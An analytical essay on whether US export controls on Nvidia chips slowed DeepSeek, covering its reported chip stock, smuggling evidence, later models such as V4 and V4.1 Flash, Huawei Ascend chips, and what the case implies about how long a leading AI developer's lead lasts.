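The H100 is 6.68 times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The H20 is therefore poorly suited to the long first stage of training. If H20s had run at the same share of their maximum speed as DeepSeek's H800s, training V3 would have taken about 18.6 million GPU-hours instead of 2.8 million, or a year instead of two months on 2,048 chips.

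When a chip generates text, the speed of its memory usually matters more than the speed of its arithmetic, because it has to read parameters and stored keys and values from memory for each new token. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating text, so the 2023 rule restricted the kind of training that produced V3 much more than the kind that turned it into R1. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, and Sihao Huang made a similar point on ChinaTalk in January 2025 and argued that the government should deal with the H20 too.

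The Biden administration issued two more rounds of rules before it left office. In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, though Nvidia could still legally sell the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of it, in China. On 13 January 2025 it released the AI diffusion rule, which CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) discusses. The rule sorted countries into tiers and was partly meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Neither round could have had much effect on V3, which DeepSeek finished training in December, or on R1, which it released a week after the diffusion rule.

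### DeepSeek's stock

DeepSeek reported in its papers that it used 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1. It is also well documented that its parent, High-Flyer, acquired 10,000 A100s before the first controls. The larger numbers come from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. Later accounts put the number of H20s at 30,000, which is the number left after subtracting the H800s and H100s from the 50,000.

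Because an H20 does so much less arithmetic, the table also converts each group into the number of H100s with the same total speed.

| Chip | Reported number | Equivalent in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Bought before the controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Legal until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never legal to sell to China |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Legal in January 2025 |

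For the first stage of training, the 50,000 Hopper chips were equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. The H100s made up a sixth of the total stock but more than a third of its arithmetic speed, so their entry in the table is one of the two most important, though it is also the least certain.

The estimate changed as people repeated it. Heim and Huang mentioned a cluster of 50,000 H800s. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Heise's *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive* described this as a possible misunderstanding. Amodei had made the same claim in interviews and corrected it in his essay. A stock of 50,000 H100s would have had twice the training capacity of the mix that SemiAnalysis described, and none of it could have been sold to China legally. Allen's report wrongly credited SemiAnalysis with evidence of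 "at least" these numbers, when the firm had written "around". Nobody has published purchase records that confirm any version. The H20s are also doubtful because chips still on order in January 2025 can't have helped to make R1.

If DeepSeek had used H100s, it would have had a reason to lie, because admitting it would have meant confessing to a breach of American law. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that V3's design supports DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s, since many of its features make sense mainly for chips with slow links. The design is good evidence that DeepSeek built V3 for H800s, and the GPU-hours it reported are plausible for that chip, but neither shows what other chips DeepSeek had. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, whereas DeepSeek named H800s in its own paper.

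Nvidia stated that DeepSeek's work was "fully export control compliant". Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, but it can't easily trace chips that its customers resell. It also had a strong reason to avoid suggesting that its products were reaching China illegally. The statement makes it less likely that DeepSeek bought banned chips directly from Nvidia, but few people had alleged that.

### How banned chips could have reached DeepSeek

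Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun only after the second rule. While the A800 and H800 were legal, buyers had little reason to pay smugglers for slightly better chips. Epoch AI cites a study from late 2023 that judged the volume of smuggled chips to be fairly low, and press investigations from 2024 that found smuggling to be widespread. Allen reports that in one of these investigations, The Information interviewed members of eight networks, each of which gave evidence of completed sales worth more than $100 million. At about $30,000 per H100, $800 million in total sales would be roughly 27,000 chips, or fewer if the price included servers or a smuggler's markup. Some smugglers also copied serial numbers from servers they had already sent to China and put them on other machines to deceive inspectors.

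By 2024, one rich customer could therefore have received 10,000 H100s, but this evidence doesn't identify DeepSeek as a buyer. Allen also notes that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 2% by shipping address. The difference is weak evidence of smuggling, because international companies often pay through a regional office and have the goods shipped elsewhere.

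Amodei wrote that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. This is right for chips inside China, but SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to H100s, which could include chips abroad. Chinese companies could legally rent H100s from cloud providers abroad, a gap CSET expected the government to address later. Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were also unrestricted until the 2023 rule. Some of the 10,000 H100s could therefore have been legal, although SemiAnalysis also reported that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres.

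The Information's later article *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to develop a successor to V3 and R1.

### What Liang said about chips

Liang said in July 2024, nine months after the second rule, that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement deserves some weight, since a Chinese executive gains little at home by saying that American policy works.

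Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power to get the same results, and he blamed weaker methods and poorer use of data, not a lack of chips. Allen quotes the estimate but took it to describe the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. ChinaTalk's analysts, Heim and Huang, also quote it but presented it as a shortage of computing power.

DeepSeek was not short of chips by ordinary standards, only compared with its much larger American rivals. According to Patel and colleagues, it had a staff of about 150 and advertised jobs with unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips. The shortage showed when millions of people tried to use the app. DeepSeek suspended new registrations and blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it far more likely that the company lacked the chips to serve everyone. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use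 60% to 80% of their computing to run models for users, so chip controls may limit a company's growth well before they prevent it from training one good model.

### Whether the controls failed

*DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from CSIS, which also published Allen's report, argued that R1 showed how quickly China could "innovate around U.S. hardware restrictions". Chinese state media drew a similar conclusion. The argument holds only if the United States meant to prevent Chinese companies from building models this good, its rules covered the chips DeepSeek used, and DeepSeek built such models anyway.

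DeepSeek did build them, with a lag of some months. The bureau had also written in 2022 that it wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips and its development of AI for military use and surveillance, so the premise about the government's aim is at least roughly right. But the rules didn't cover A100s when High-Flyer bought them, or H800s during most of 2023. Allen concludes that DeepSeek's success largely reflects the flaws of the first rule. That rule did fail, in that Nvidia got around it within months and the government took a year to respond. But it failed because it was badly drafted, which is little evidence about whether a stricter rule would work.

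Even a perfect export rule in October 2022 might not have prevented V3, because DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, already owned 10,000 A100s. An A100 has a little under a third of the H800's 16-bit speed, so V3's first stage of training would have taken about 8.4 million GPU-hours on A100s running at the same fraction of their peak speed. High-Flyer's chips could have finished that in five weeks. In practice the run would have taken longer, because A100s can't do fast 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and High-Flyer also needed them for trading, but even at half that efficiency it would have taken only ten weeks. DeepSeek would, however, have had less capacity left for experiments.

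### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Others besides Brookings suggested that scarcity could speed China up. Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND wrote that limits on chips pushed companies such as DeepSeek to optimise, which lowered their costs. Heim, who also works at RAND, read the episode differently. Allen quotes the law professor Angela Zhang, who called China's gains in efficiency a direct response to the restrictions.

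For this to be true, DeepSeek must have been short of chips, and the shortage must have led it to efficiencies it would not otherwise have sought. The best example is its work on traffic between chips, which dealt with a weakness that existed only because of the 2022 rule. The rest of the evidence supports the claim less well. Allen objects that every leading developer was already pursuing efficiency, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls, because in fast trading a tiny delay costs money. The dates support him, since DeepSeek published its design with many small experts in January 2024, only three months after the second rule, and so had probably begun the work while H800s were still on sale.

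Heim and Huang argue almost the opposite, that developers may need many chips for trial and error before they can find ways to use fewer. DeepSeek had many chips because High-Flyer had bought them early. In July 2024, 21 months after the first rule, Liang thought Chinese developers were still less efficient than the best American ones, which counts against the idea that scarcity makes developers unusually efficient.

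The evidence from other companies is mixed. Meta had plenty of chips and trained Llama far less efficiently than DeepSeek trained V3, which fits this reading. But Google also had plenty of chips, and its first reasoning model was cheaper than R1.

Even if the export controls made DeepSeek more efficient, they did not necessarily help China relative to the United States. Heim and Huang say better methods have an "access effect", which lets a small company reach a given level of ability, and a "performance effect", which lets a company with more chips reach a higher one. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on much larger clusters. Brookings' argument holds only if Chinese companies keep finding more efficient methods that their rivals can't copy, or if China later makes enough good chips of its own to use with those methods.

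### Whether the controls needed more time

Heim and Huang argued that serious restrictions had begun only in October 2023 and hadn't yet had time to show their effect. Patel and colleagues also said the lag in the controls was key to how DeepSeek got so many chips. The reasoning is that a data centre keeps working for years after a ban, so a company feels the effect only when it needs to add or replace chips. Heim and Huang expected this to happen when a new model required about 100,000 chips.

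This reading fits the dates best. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s about a year after the H800 ban, using only a fifth of the H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to the company. American companies were building much larger clusters. Allen reports that the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's xAI had recently grown to 200,000 H100s, about eight times the training capacity of DeepSeek's reported Hopper chips.

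Anyone can use this argument to explain away any Chinese success by saying that the controls' effect is still to come. Heim and Huang named a condition for that effect, a model that needs 100,000 chips, but gave no date. The rules they described also still let a lot of computing power reach China. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had produced more than a million H20s in nine months. Together these chips equal about 150,000 H100s at arithmetic and may match a million H100s at generating text. The controls of January 2025 were therefore incomplete as well as slow, and a stock of H20s would not shrink as long as Nvidia could legally sell more.

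### Tens of thousands of chips or millions

Amodei doubted that the export controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He therefore did not see DeepSeek's chip supply as a sign that the controls had failed, because they could still determine whether China got millions of chips.

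This is doubtful as an account of what the government intended. The 2022 rule applied to every chip above its thresholds, and the bureau did not allow the usual exception for low-value shipments. The officials who designed the rule expected Chinese companies to be left with the V100. They were evidently trying to stop tens of thousands of A100s, but they failed.

Amodei's claim about what export controls can achieve is better supported. The eight smuggling networks that The Information described had sold about $800 million worth of chips, close to the amount he thought smugglers could hide. A million H100s would cost about $30 billion, far more than that. But his argument had a problem in January 2025, because China didn't need to smuggle a million chips if it could legally buy a million H20s. Amodei saw this and wanted the H20 banned as well.

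Amodei also took DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, arguing that without them the company would have had only H100s. The 30,000 H20s support this, since DeepSeek would surely have bought something faster for training if it had been free to choose, but the H800s don't, since they were nearly as good as H100s. His claim that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies looks wrong once the H20s' lower speed is counted. He put DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at a third to a half of the number in Colossus, but their total arithmetic speed was only a sixth to a quarter of Colossus's. His two arguments are hard to reconcile, since the more the controls had reduced DeepSeek's capacity, the weaker the claim that they hardly constrained it.

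A reader of the LessWrong version, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, raised a different objection, that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost at once. The reader added that these countries might still lack the chips to run the models at a competitive scale. In that case, export controls would preserve the leader's advantage in using a model even after others had stolen it.

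### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the export controls on DeepSeek would require comparing its record with how it would have done with unrestricted access to chips. No one can observe the latter, so anyone who says the controls worked or backfired is guessing at it.

The models DeepSeek released are compatible with very different guesses about how much the controls slowed it. Suppose free access to chips would have let DeepSeek use four times as much compute for V3. At Amodei's rate of progress, fourfold a year, the extra compute would have been equivalent to a year of progress. That is more than the seven to ten months by which he thought V3 trailed, so the controls would explain the whole lag. If plentiful chips had also made the engineers less careful, so that they used the compute half as well, the benefit would fall to six months. If they had used it a quarter as well,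 there would be no benefit, and the controls would not have slowed DeepSeek at all.

Nvidia couldn't make enough chips for everyone, which people who imagine a world without export controls also tend to forget. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* imagined tens of millions of the best chips flowing into China. That is hard to reconcile with a shortage in which, as Allen recounts, Oracle's founder and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive over dinner to sell them more. Allen concludes that the chips Nvidia could not sell to China went to other customers, usually American ones. Each chip diverted to an American customer therefore widened the gap between the two countries by two, because China had one fewer and the United States had one more. A comparison that looks only at DeepSeek would miss the American gain.

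Comparing Chinese models before and after the controls doesn't solve the problem either. The first rule came into force in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, after which American companies began spending far more on AI. The controls are therefore only one of several possible reasons for Chinese models falling behind or catching up since then. The closest substitute for the missing comparison is DeepSeek itself in later years, because the company and much of its staff stayed the same while its H800s aged, its rivals' clusters grew and the rules on its access to chips changed.

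## DeepSeek's later models as a test of tighter controls

In January 2025, some people expected a shortage of chips to make DeepSeek more efficient, while others expected it to fall behind once the export controls had time to work. DeepSeek did slip by a few months, and in 2026 it acknowledged that it was short of computing power. But the US government both tightened and loosened its rules during this period, and some other Chinese companies did better than DeepSeek under the same rules.

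### The rules after R1

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, according to a securities filing Nvidia made that month. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit just under the 2023 export limits. The new requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, so the government was now restricting chips that were good at running models as well as those that were good at training them.

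The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences, but on 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter in which the ban began, but only about $50 million in the quarter to October, although it could get licences again.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. For chips that score below 21,000 for performance and have memory bandwidth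 below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The H200 scores about 15,800, which is above the 2023 performance limit of 4,800.

The rule has several conditions. China's total purchases of a chip can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Exports to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries still face a presumption of refusal. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

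China was again reluctant to buy, signalling that it would allow purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

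In nine months, the American government went from stopping sales of the H20 to offering licences for a chip 6.7 times as fast at arithmetic. DeepSeek's legal supply of new Nvidia chips probably shrank after R1, but partly because of decisions made in Beijing, so the company's later record is a poor test of the American rules alone.

### Sixteen months to a new base model

DeepSeek released V3 less than eight months after V2. It then took 16 months to release the next new base model, V4, which came out as a preview on 24 April 2026.

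The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the newspaper's sources, the company ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used the Ascends to run the model. The newspaper also reported that preparing the training data had taken longer than expected. If the report is right, the successor was delayed partly by an attempt to switch suppliers, which is an indirect effect of the controls, and partly by data preparation, which had nothing to do with chips.

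The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. If true, this would support the opposite conclusion, because it would mean that chips got past the controls. Software that DeepSeek published in December 2026 for running its models supports Blackwell, but this is weak corroboration, because DeepSeek publishes its software for users everywhere, and most of those outside China can buy Blackwell chips legally.

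Accounts of which chips DeepSeek used for V4 also conflict. On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Ascend chips. The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states more narrowly that DeepSeek tested one technique for overlapping communication with computation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. That test does not show that the whole model was trained on Ascend chips, so Fortune's account needs better support.

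### How much computing V4 took

V4 Pro, the larger version, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives its training compute:

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

This is three times as much as V3 and slightly below the lowest estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier.

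If DeepSeek's chips ran as fast as they had for V3, the text-prediction stage of V4 Pro's training would have taken about 7.9 million H800 GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to the company in January 2025 could have done that in 33 days. So if SemiAnalysis was right about the H800s, DeepSeek didn't need Ascends or smuggled Blackwells for V4's final run. The final run also doesn't explain the 16 months, which must have gone mostly into experiments, failed attempts and the updates to V3 and R1, all of which had to share the same chips.

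This calculation can't show that the controls had no effect. A company with more chips might have trained a much larger model, and the controls could have worked by keeping DeepSeek from trying.

DeepSeek did keep finding ways to use less computing. With a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values. The company also made its models less dependent on fast links between chips. V3 had limited each token to experts in four servers, to spare the H800's slow network, and V4 has no such limit. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, so that the chips can compute on one group while the data for the next is on its way. For each token sent to an expert, the chip performs $6hd$ operations and moves $3h$ bytes, where $h$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token and $d$ is the internal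 width of the expert. The ratio is

$$\frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144\ \text{operations per byte}$$

Communication adds no time as long as a chip's links can deliver one byte in the time the chip takes to do 6,144 operations. At the 385 trillion operations per second that DeepSeek's H800s achieved for V3, this requires 63 gigabytes per second. The H800 transfers 160 gigabytes per second within a server and 50 between servers, so the slow links that set it apart from the H100 would now matter much less.

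These savings fit the idea that scarcity leads to efficiency. But DeepSeek published the Nvidia version of the technique, so American companies can use it too. The resulting models were also not dramatically cheaper than American ones of the same ability. CAISI compared V4 Pro, at its launch price, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which had a similar overall score. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Prices include profit margins, so this is only a rough comparison of efficiency.

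### Too few chips to serve everyone

The clearest evidence of a shortage comes from how DeepSeek sold V4. At launch it said that the Pro version would cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash version because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered large numbers of its new Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year. The price took a different path:

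| Date in 2026 | Price of V4 Pro's output, per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 24 April | About 24 yuan ($3.48) |
| May | 6 yuan, after DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent |
| 13 August | 27 yuan at peak hours, 13.5 yuan at other times |
| 14 September | DeepSeek sends all requests to V4.1 Flash, at 8 yuan or 4 yuan |

The May discount is odd for a company without enough chips, and suggests that DeepSeek cared more about winning customers at the time. By August it was rationing computing capacity by charging double at peak times. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) reports that the peak rates applied from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. A company prices this way when its machines are full during office hours and partly idle at night.

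The higher prices may reflect a worldwide rise in computing costs as well as a shortage of chips in China. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reported in May that Amazon, Microsoft and some Chinese cloud companies had raised prices by up to 463% as computing became more expensive. It also reported that the price of high-bandwidth memory had risen more than sixfold in six months.

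DeepSeek responded by again reducing the computation and memory its models need. V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September, has 552 billion parameters but uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, while V4 Pro uses 49 billion for both. The new model also needs a quarter of the fast memory its predecessor needed for stored keys and values. This reduction in memory is the theme of DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression* (2026).

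When DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1 Flash, it said the model beat V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed, and that it would retire V4 Pro until a larger V4.1 was ready. DeepSeek may therefore have retired V4 Pro as much for sound engineering reasons as because it was forced to economize. But Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai that V4.1 Flash still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 on GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

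### Running models on Huawei's chips

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek and Huawei released a first set of jointly developed tools that make Ascend chips easier to program, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash, and said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for the model.

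TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives the company's figures for a two-hour period. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, half the users waited less than 277 milliseconds for the first word, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user. The system had already processed most of the input in earlier requests and could reuse the stored results, which makes the short wait less impressive.

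DeepSeek also compared the Ascend with an unnamed rival chip, which the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) inferred was a Blackwell from the software's hardware requirements. At off-peak prices, an Ascend earned about 118 yuan ($17) an hour, roughly a third as much as the rival. According to a market digest from the Chinese financial site CFi (2026), the Ascend generated output for each user 94% as fast as the rival when there were few users. At full load, it processed input at 33% of the rival's rate and generated output at 42%. If these figures are right, a data centre needs two or three Ascends to do the work of one Blackwell.

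None of this shows that DeepSeek can train a leading model on Ascends. The first stage of training is more vulnerable to faults than running a model is, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks and one fault can stop them all. When a company runs a model, it can split the chips into groups that answer different requests, so a fault in one group affects only that group's users. Still, using Ascends to answer requests frees Nvidia chips for training, and stockbrokers quoted in another CFi digest (2026) expect Chinese companies to divide the work this way. Ascends could also do much of the work of reinforcement learning, which is mostly generating text.

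Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, seems to have gone further than DeepSeek. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. The model soon became one of the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there depends heavily on price, so it is weak evidence of how LongCat compares with frontier models. But LongCat makes it hard to argue that Chinese chips can't train a useful large model at all.

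### The size of the computing gap

Huawei's ability to make up for missing Nvidia chips depends more on how many chips it can make than on how good each one is. The controls on chips have helped Huawei by removing its main competitor, but separate controls on chipmaking equipment limit its output. In the SemiAnalysis article *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) report that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei sells the weaker ones in several lower grades. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

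Huawei would have a large gap to fill. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's computing at 74%. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now usually called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek doesn't publish its spending, so nobody can make the same comparison for it.

These figures describe the gap at one time, but the debate over controls is about whether it grew. In April 2026, Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that the overall gap in computing had not changed much, though the gap in compute used for the largest training runs had widened somewhat. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips while export controls and a weaker chip industry held Chinese companies back.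 Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

### The predictions of January 2025

| Prediction | Made by | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper models will reduce demand for chips | Investors | Wrong. American companies spent far more, and even DeepSeek tripled its training compute for V4 |
| Companies will spend efficiency gains on better models | Amodei | Right |
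| The leaders will pull ahead again as spending on reinforcement learning grows | Amodei | Right for long tasks in 2025, less so for mathematics |
| A shortage will limit a company's growth before it prevents the training of a good model | Heim and Huang | Right for DeepSeek in 2026 |
| The controls will have their effect when a model needs about 100,000 chips | Heim and Huang | Untested |
| Scarcity will speed up Chinese progress | Brookings | Half right. DeepSeek became more efficient but didn't keep pace |
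| Controls can keep China from getting millions of advanced chips | Amodei | Consistent with the record so far |

Heim and Huang's prediction about growth is the most impressive, because it was specific and contradicted the prevailing view at the time. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro but then couldn't offer it cheaply to everyone who wanted it. Heim and Huang's prediction about 100,000 chips remains unresolved, since that many H800s could have trained V4 Pro to predict text in less than four days.

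Brookings' argument holds up better than the table's summary may suggest. V4's methods are real advances, and DeepSeek developed them while it was short of chips. But to speed up Chinese progress relative to America's, the efficiency gains had to outweigh the lost computing, and for DeepSeek they did not. R1 and V3 had passed American models that were four to six months old on Epoch's index, while CAISI put V4 about eight months behind.

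Amodei's last prediction held only in a limited sense. Nobody has shown that China obtained millions of advanced chips, but American rules allowed large sales of the H200 from January 2026. China's own reluctance to buy chips helped limit its supply, which Amodei had expected the controls to do.

### Other causes

Serving users would have strained DeepSeek's chip supply even without export controls. R1 brought the company millions of users within weeks, and every day they tied up chips that it could otherwise have used for experiments. American companies face the same conflict, but they can use subscription revenue to buy more of the best chips. DeepSeek was giving its app away and could not freely buy those chips. Demand and the controls therefore worsened each other's effects, and no figures exist that would separate the two.

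The record of other Chinese companies fits less well with the idea that the controls explain DeepSeek's slip. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba worked under the same American rules. Z.ai probably spent less on computing than DeepSeek did, yet its GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5 on Epoch's index shortly before DeepSeek's V4 scored just below GPT-5. Distillation may have helped some of these companies more than it helped DeepSeek. Other likely reasons for the slip are specific to DeepSeek, such as its reported trouble with Ascend chips and its decision to focus on long texts and low running costs. Gul describes a field of dozens of Chinese developers with different strengths, in which DeepSeek could lose its place without China falling back.

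Faster American spending could account for the rest. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of $r$ a year, and the leader's compute grows $k$ times as much as the follower's over some period. The follower's lag then grows by

$$\text{extra lag in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

DeepSeek's lag grew by about three months, which requires a $k$ of only 1.3 if $r = 3$, or 1.8 if $r = 10$. American companies could have outgrown DeepSeek by that much just because they had more money, even if DeepSeek had been free to buy any chip. In that case, the controls would explain the longer lag only if DeepSeek could have afforded to keep up.

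It is unclear whether DeepSeek could have afforded more chips for V4, because it had no outside investors while it was making the model. It closed its first funding round in June 2026. According to Liu, the internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), and DeepSeek was reportedly seeking another 50 billion yuan. At $30,000 each, Tencent's share alone would pay for almost 50,000 H100s, which would have twice the training capacity of the chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek in January 2025. If the company's next large model still falls further behind, lack of money will be a much weaker explanation than it was for V4.

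## How far one case supports claims about a leader's remaining time

People who cite DeepSeek usually want to answer a larger question: how long would the first developer of very powerful AI have before others caught up? Written out in full, the argument from DeepSeek has five steps:

1. A follower, DeepSeek, came close to the frontier.
2. It did so within months.
3. The United States, where the leaders are, tried to prevent this and could not.
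4. The same will hold for AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage or to cause a catastrophe.
5. So whoever builds such AI first will have only months to act before others have it too.

The measured lags, mostly four to nine months, support the first two steps. Support for the third is weaker. American rules still allowed sales of the chips that DeepSeek says it used, so the release of V3 and R1 does not show that the United States was unable to prevent it. The fourth step is the most doubtful, because neither model was anywhere near decisive or catastrophic.

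### Yudkowsky and Amodei

Before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued that others would soon catch up with the leader in AI. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, "5 other actors" will be able to as well. He reasoned that AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so ever weaker groups can build the same thing with an ever smaller share of the world's computing. If all the powerful developers held back, he argued, they would only delay this. He concluded that the first developer must use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. He did not commit to an exact lag, and elsewhere in the essay he put it at six months, a year or three years.

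In January 2025, by contrast, Amodei suggested that AI helping to build its successors could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He said this was only a possibility and that it depended on China failing to get millions of chips.

Yudkowsky and Amodei could both be right, because their claims are about different things. A catastrophe requires only that somebody reaches a dangerous level of ability, however far ahead the leader is by then, while a leader has a decisive advantage only if nobody else is close. If followers reach every level two years late while the leader pulls away ever faster, the danger Yudkowsky describes and the durable lead Amodei describes both occur. Evidence that DeepSeek matched an older American model bears directly on Yudkowsky's claim and much less on Amodei's.

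### Models the public could not use

When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI already had a better model than o1. It had announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, 31 days before R1, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Epoch AI's scores, which shift slightly between editions, put R1 about three points below o1 and more than seven below o3. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so R1 was perhaps half a year behind o3 on the day DeepSeek released it. The gap was smaller if OpenAI improved o3 between December and April.

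The time for which a leader alone has some ability can be written as

$$\text{lead} = \text{lag between releases} + h_L - h_F$$

where $h_L$ is how long the leader had its model before releasing it and $h_F$ is how long the follower had its own. The first Chinese model to pass o3 on Epoch's index came out 9.4 months after o3's release. Counted from the announcement, the interval is about 13 months, less however long the Chinese company, Moonshot, had kept its model to itself. The correction can also be small, since DeepSeek had a working reasoning model of its own before it released V3.

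Anthropic's Mythos is a larger example. Amodei said the company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In between, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. He was describing a commercial loss, but those four months still count as part of the lead for anyone worried about what a leader might do with a powerful model.

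The same article, however, reports that in October Anthropic said China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, less than eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. Hacking had been the field in which Chinese models were furthest behind. Adding the hidden months lengthens the lead, but in this case it is still months rather than years.

### What the leader gave away

It helped DeepSeek to know that o1's approach worked. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once one man had done it. A company that built AI capable of giving it a decisive advantage might tell nobody, and followers would then not know that its approach worked.

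But secrecy would have to cover algorithms as well as the finished model. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could take a company's new algorithms even if the company never built or deployed a dangerous model with them. Better algorithms matter most to a follower that already has chips.

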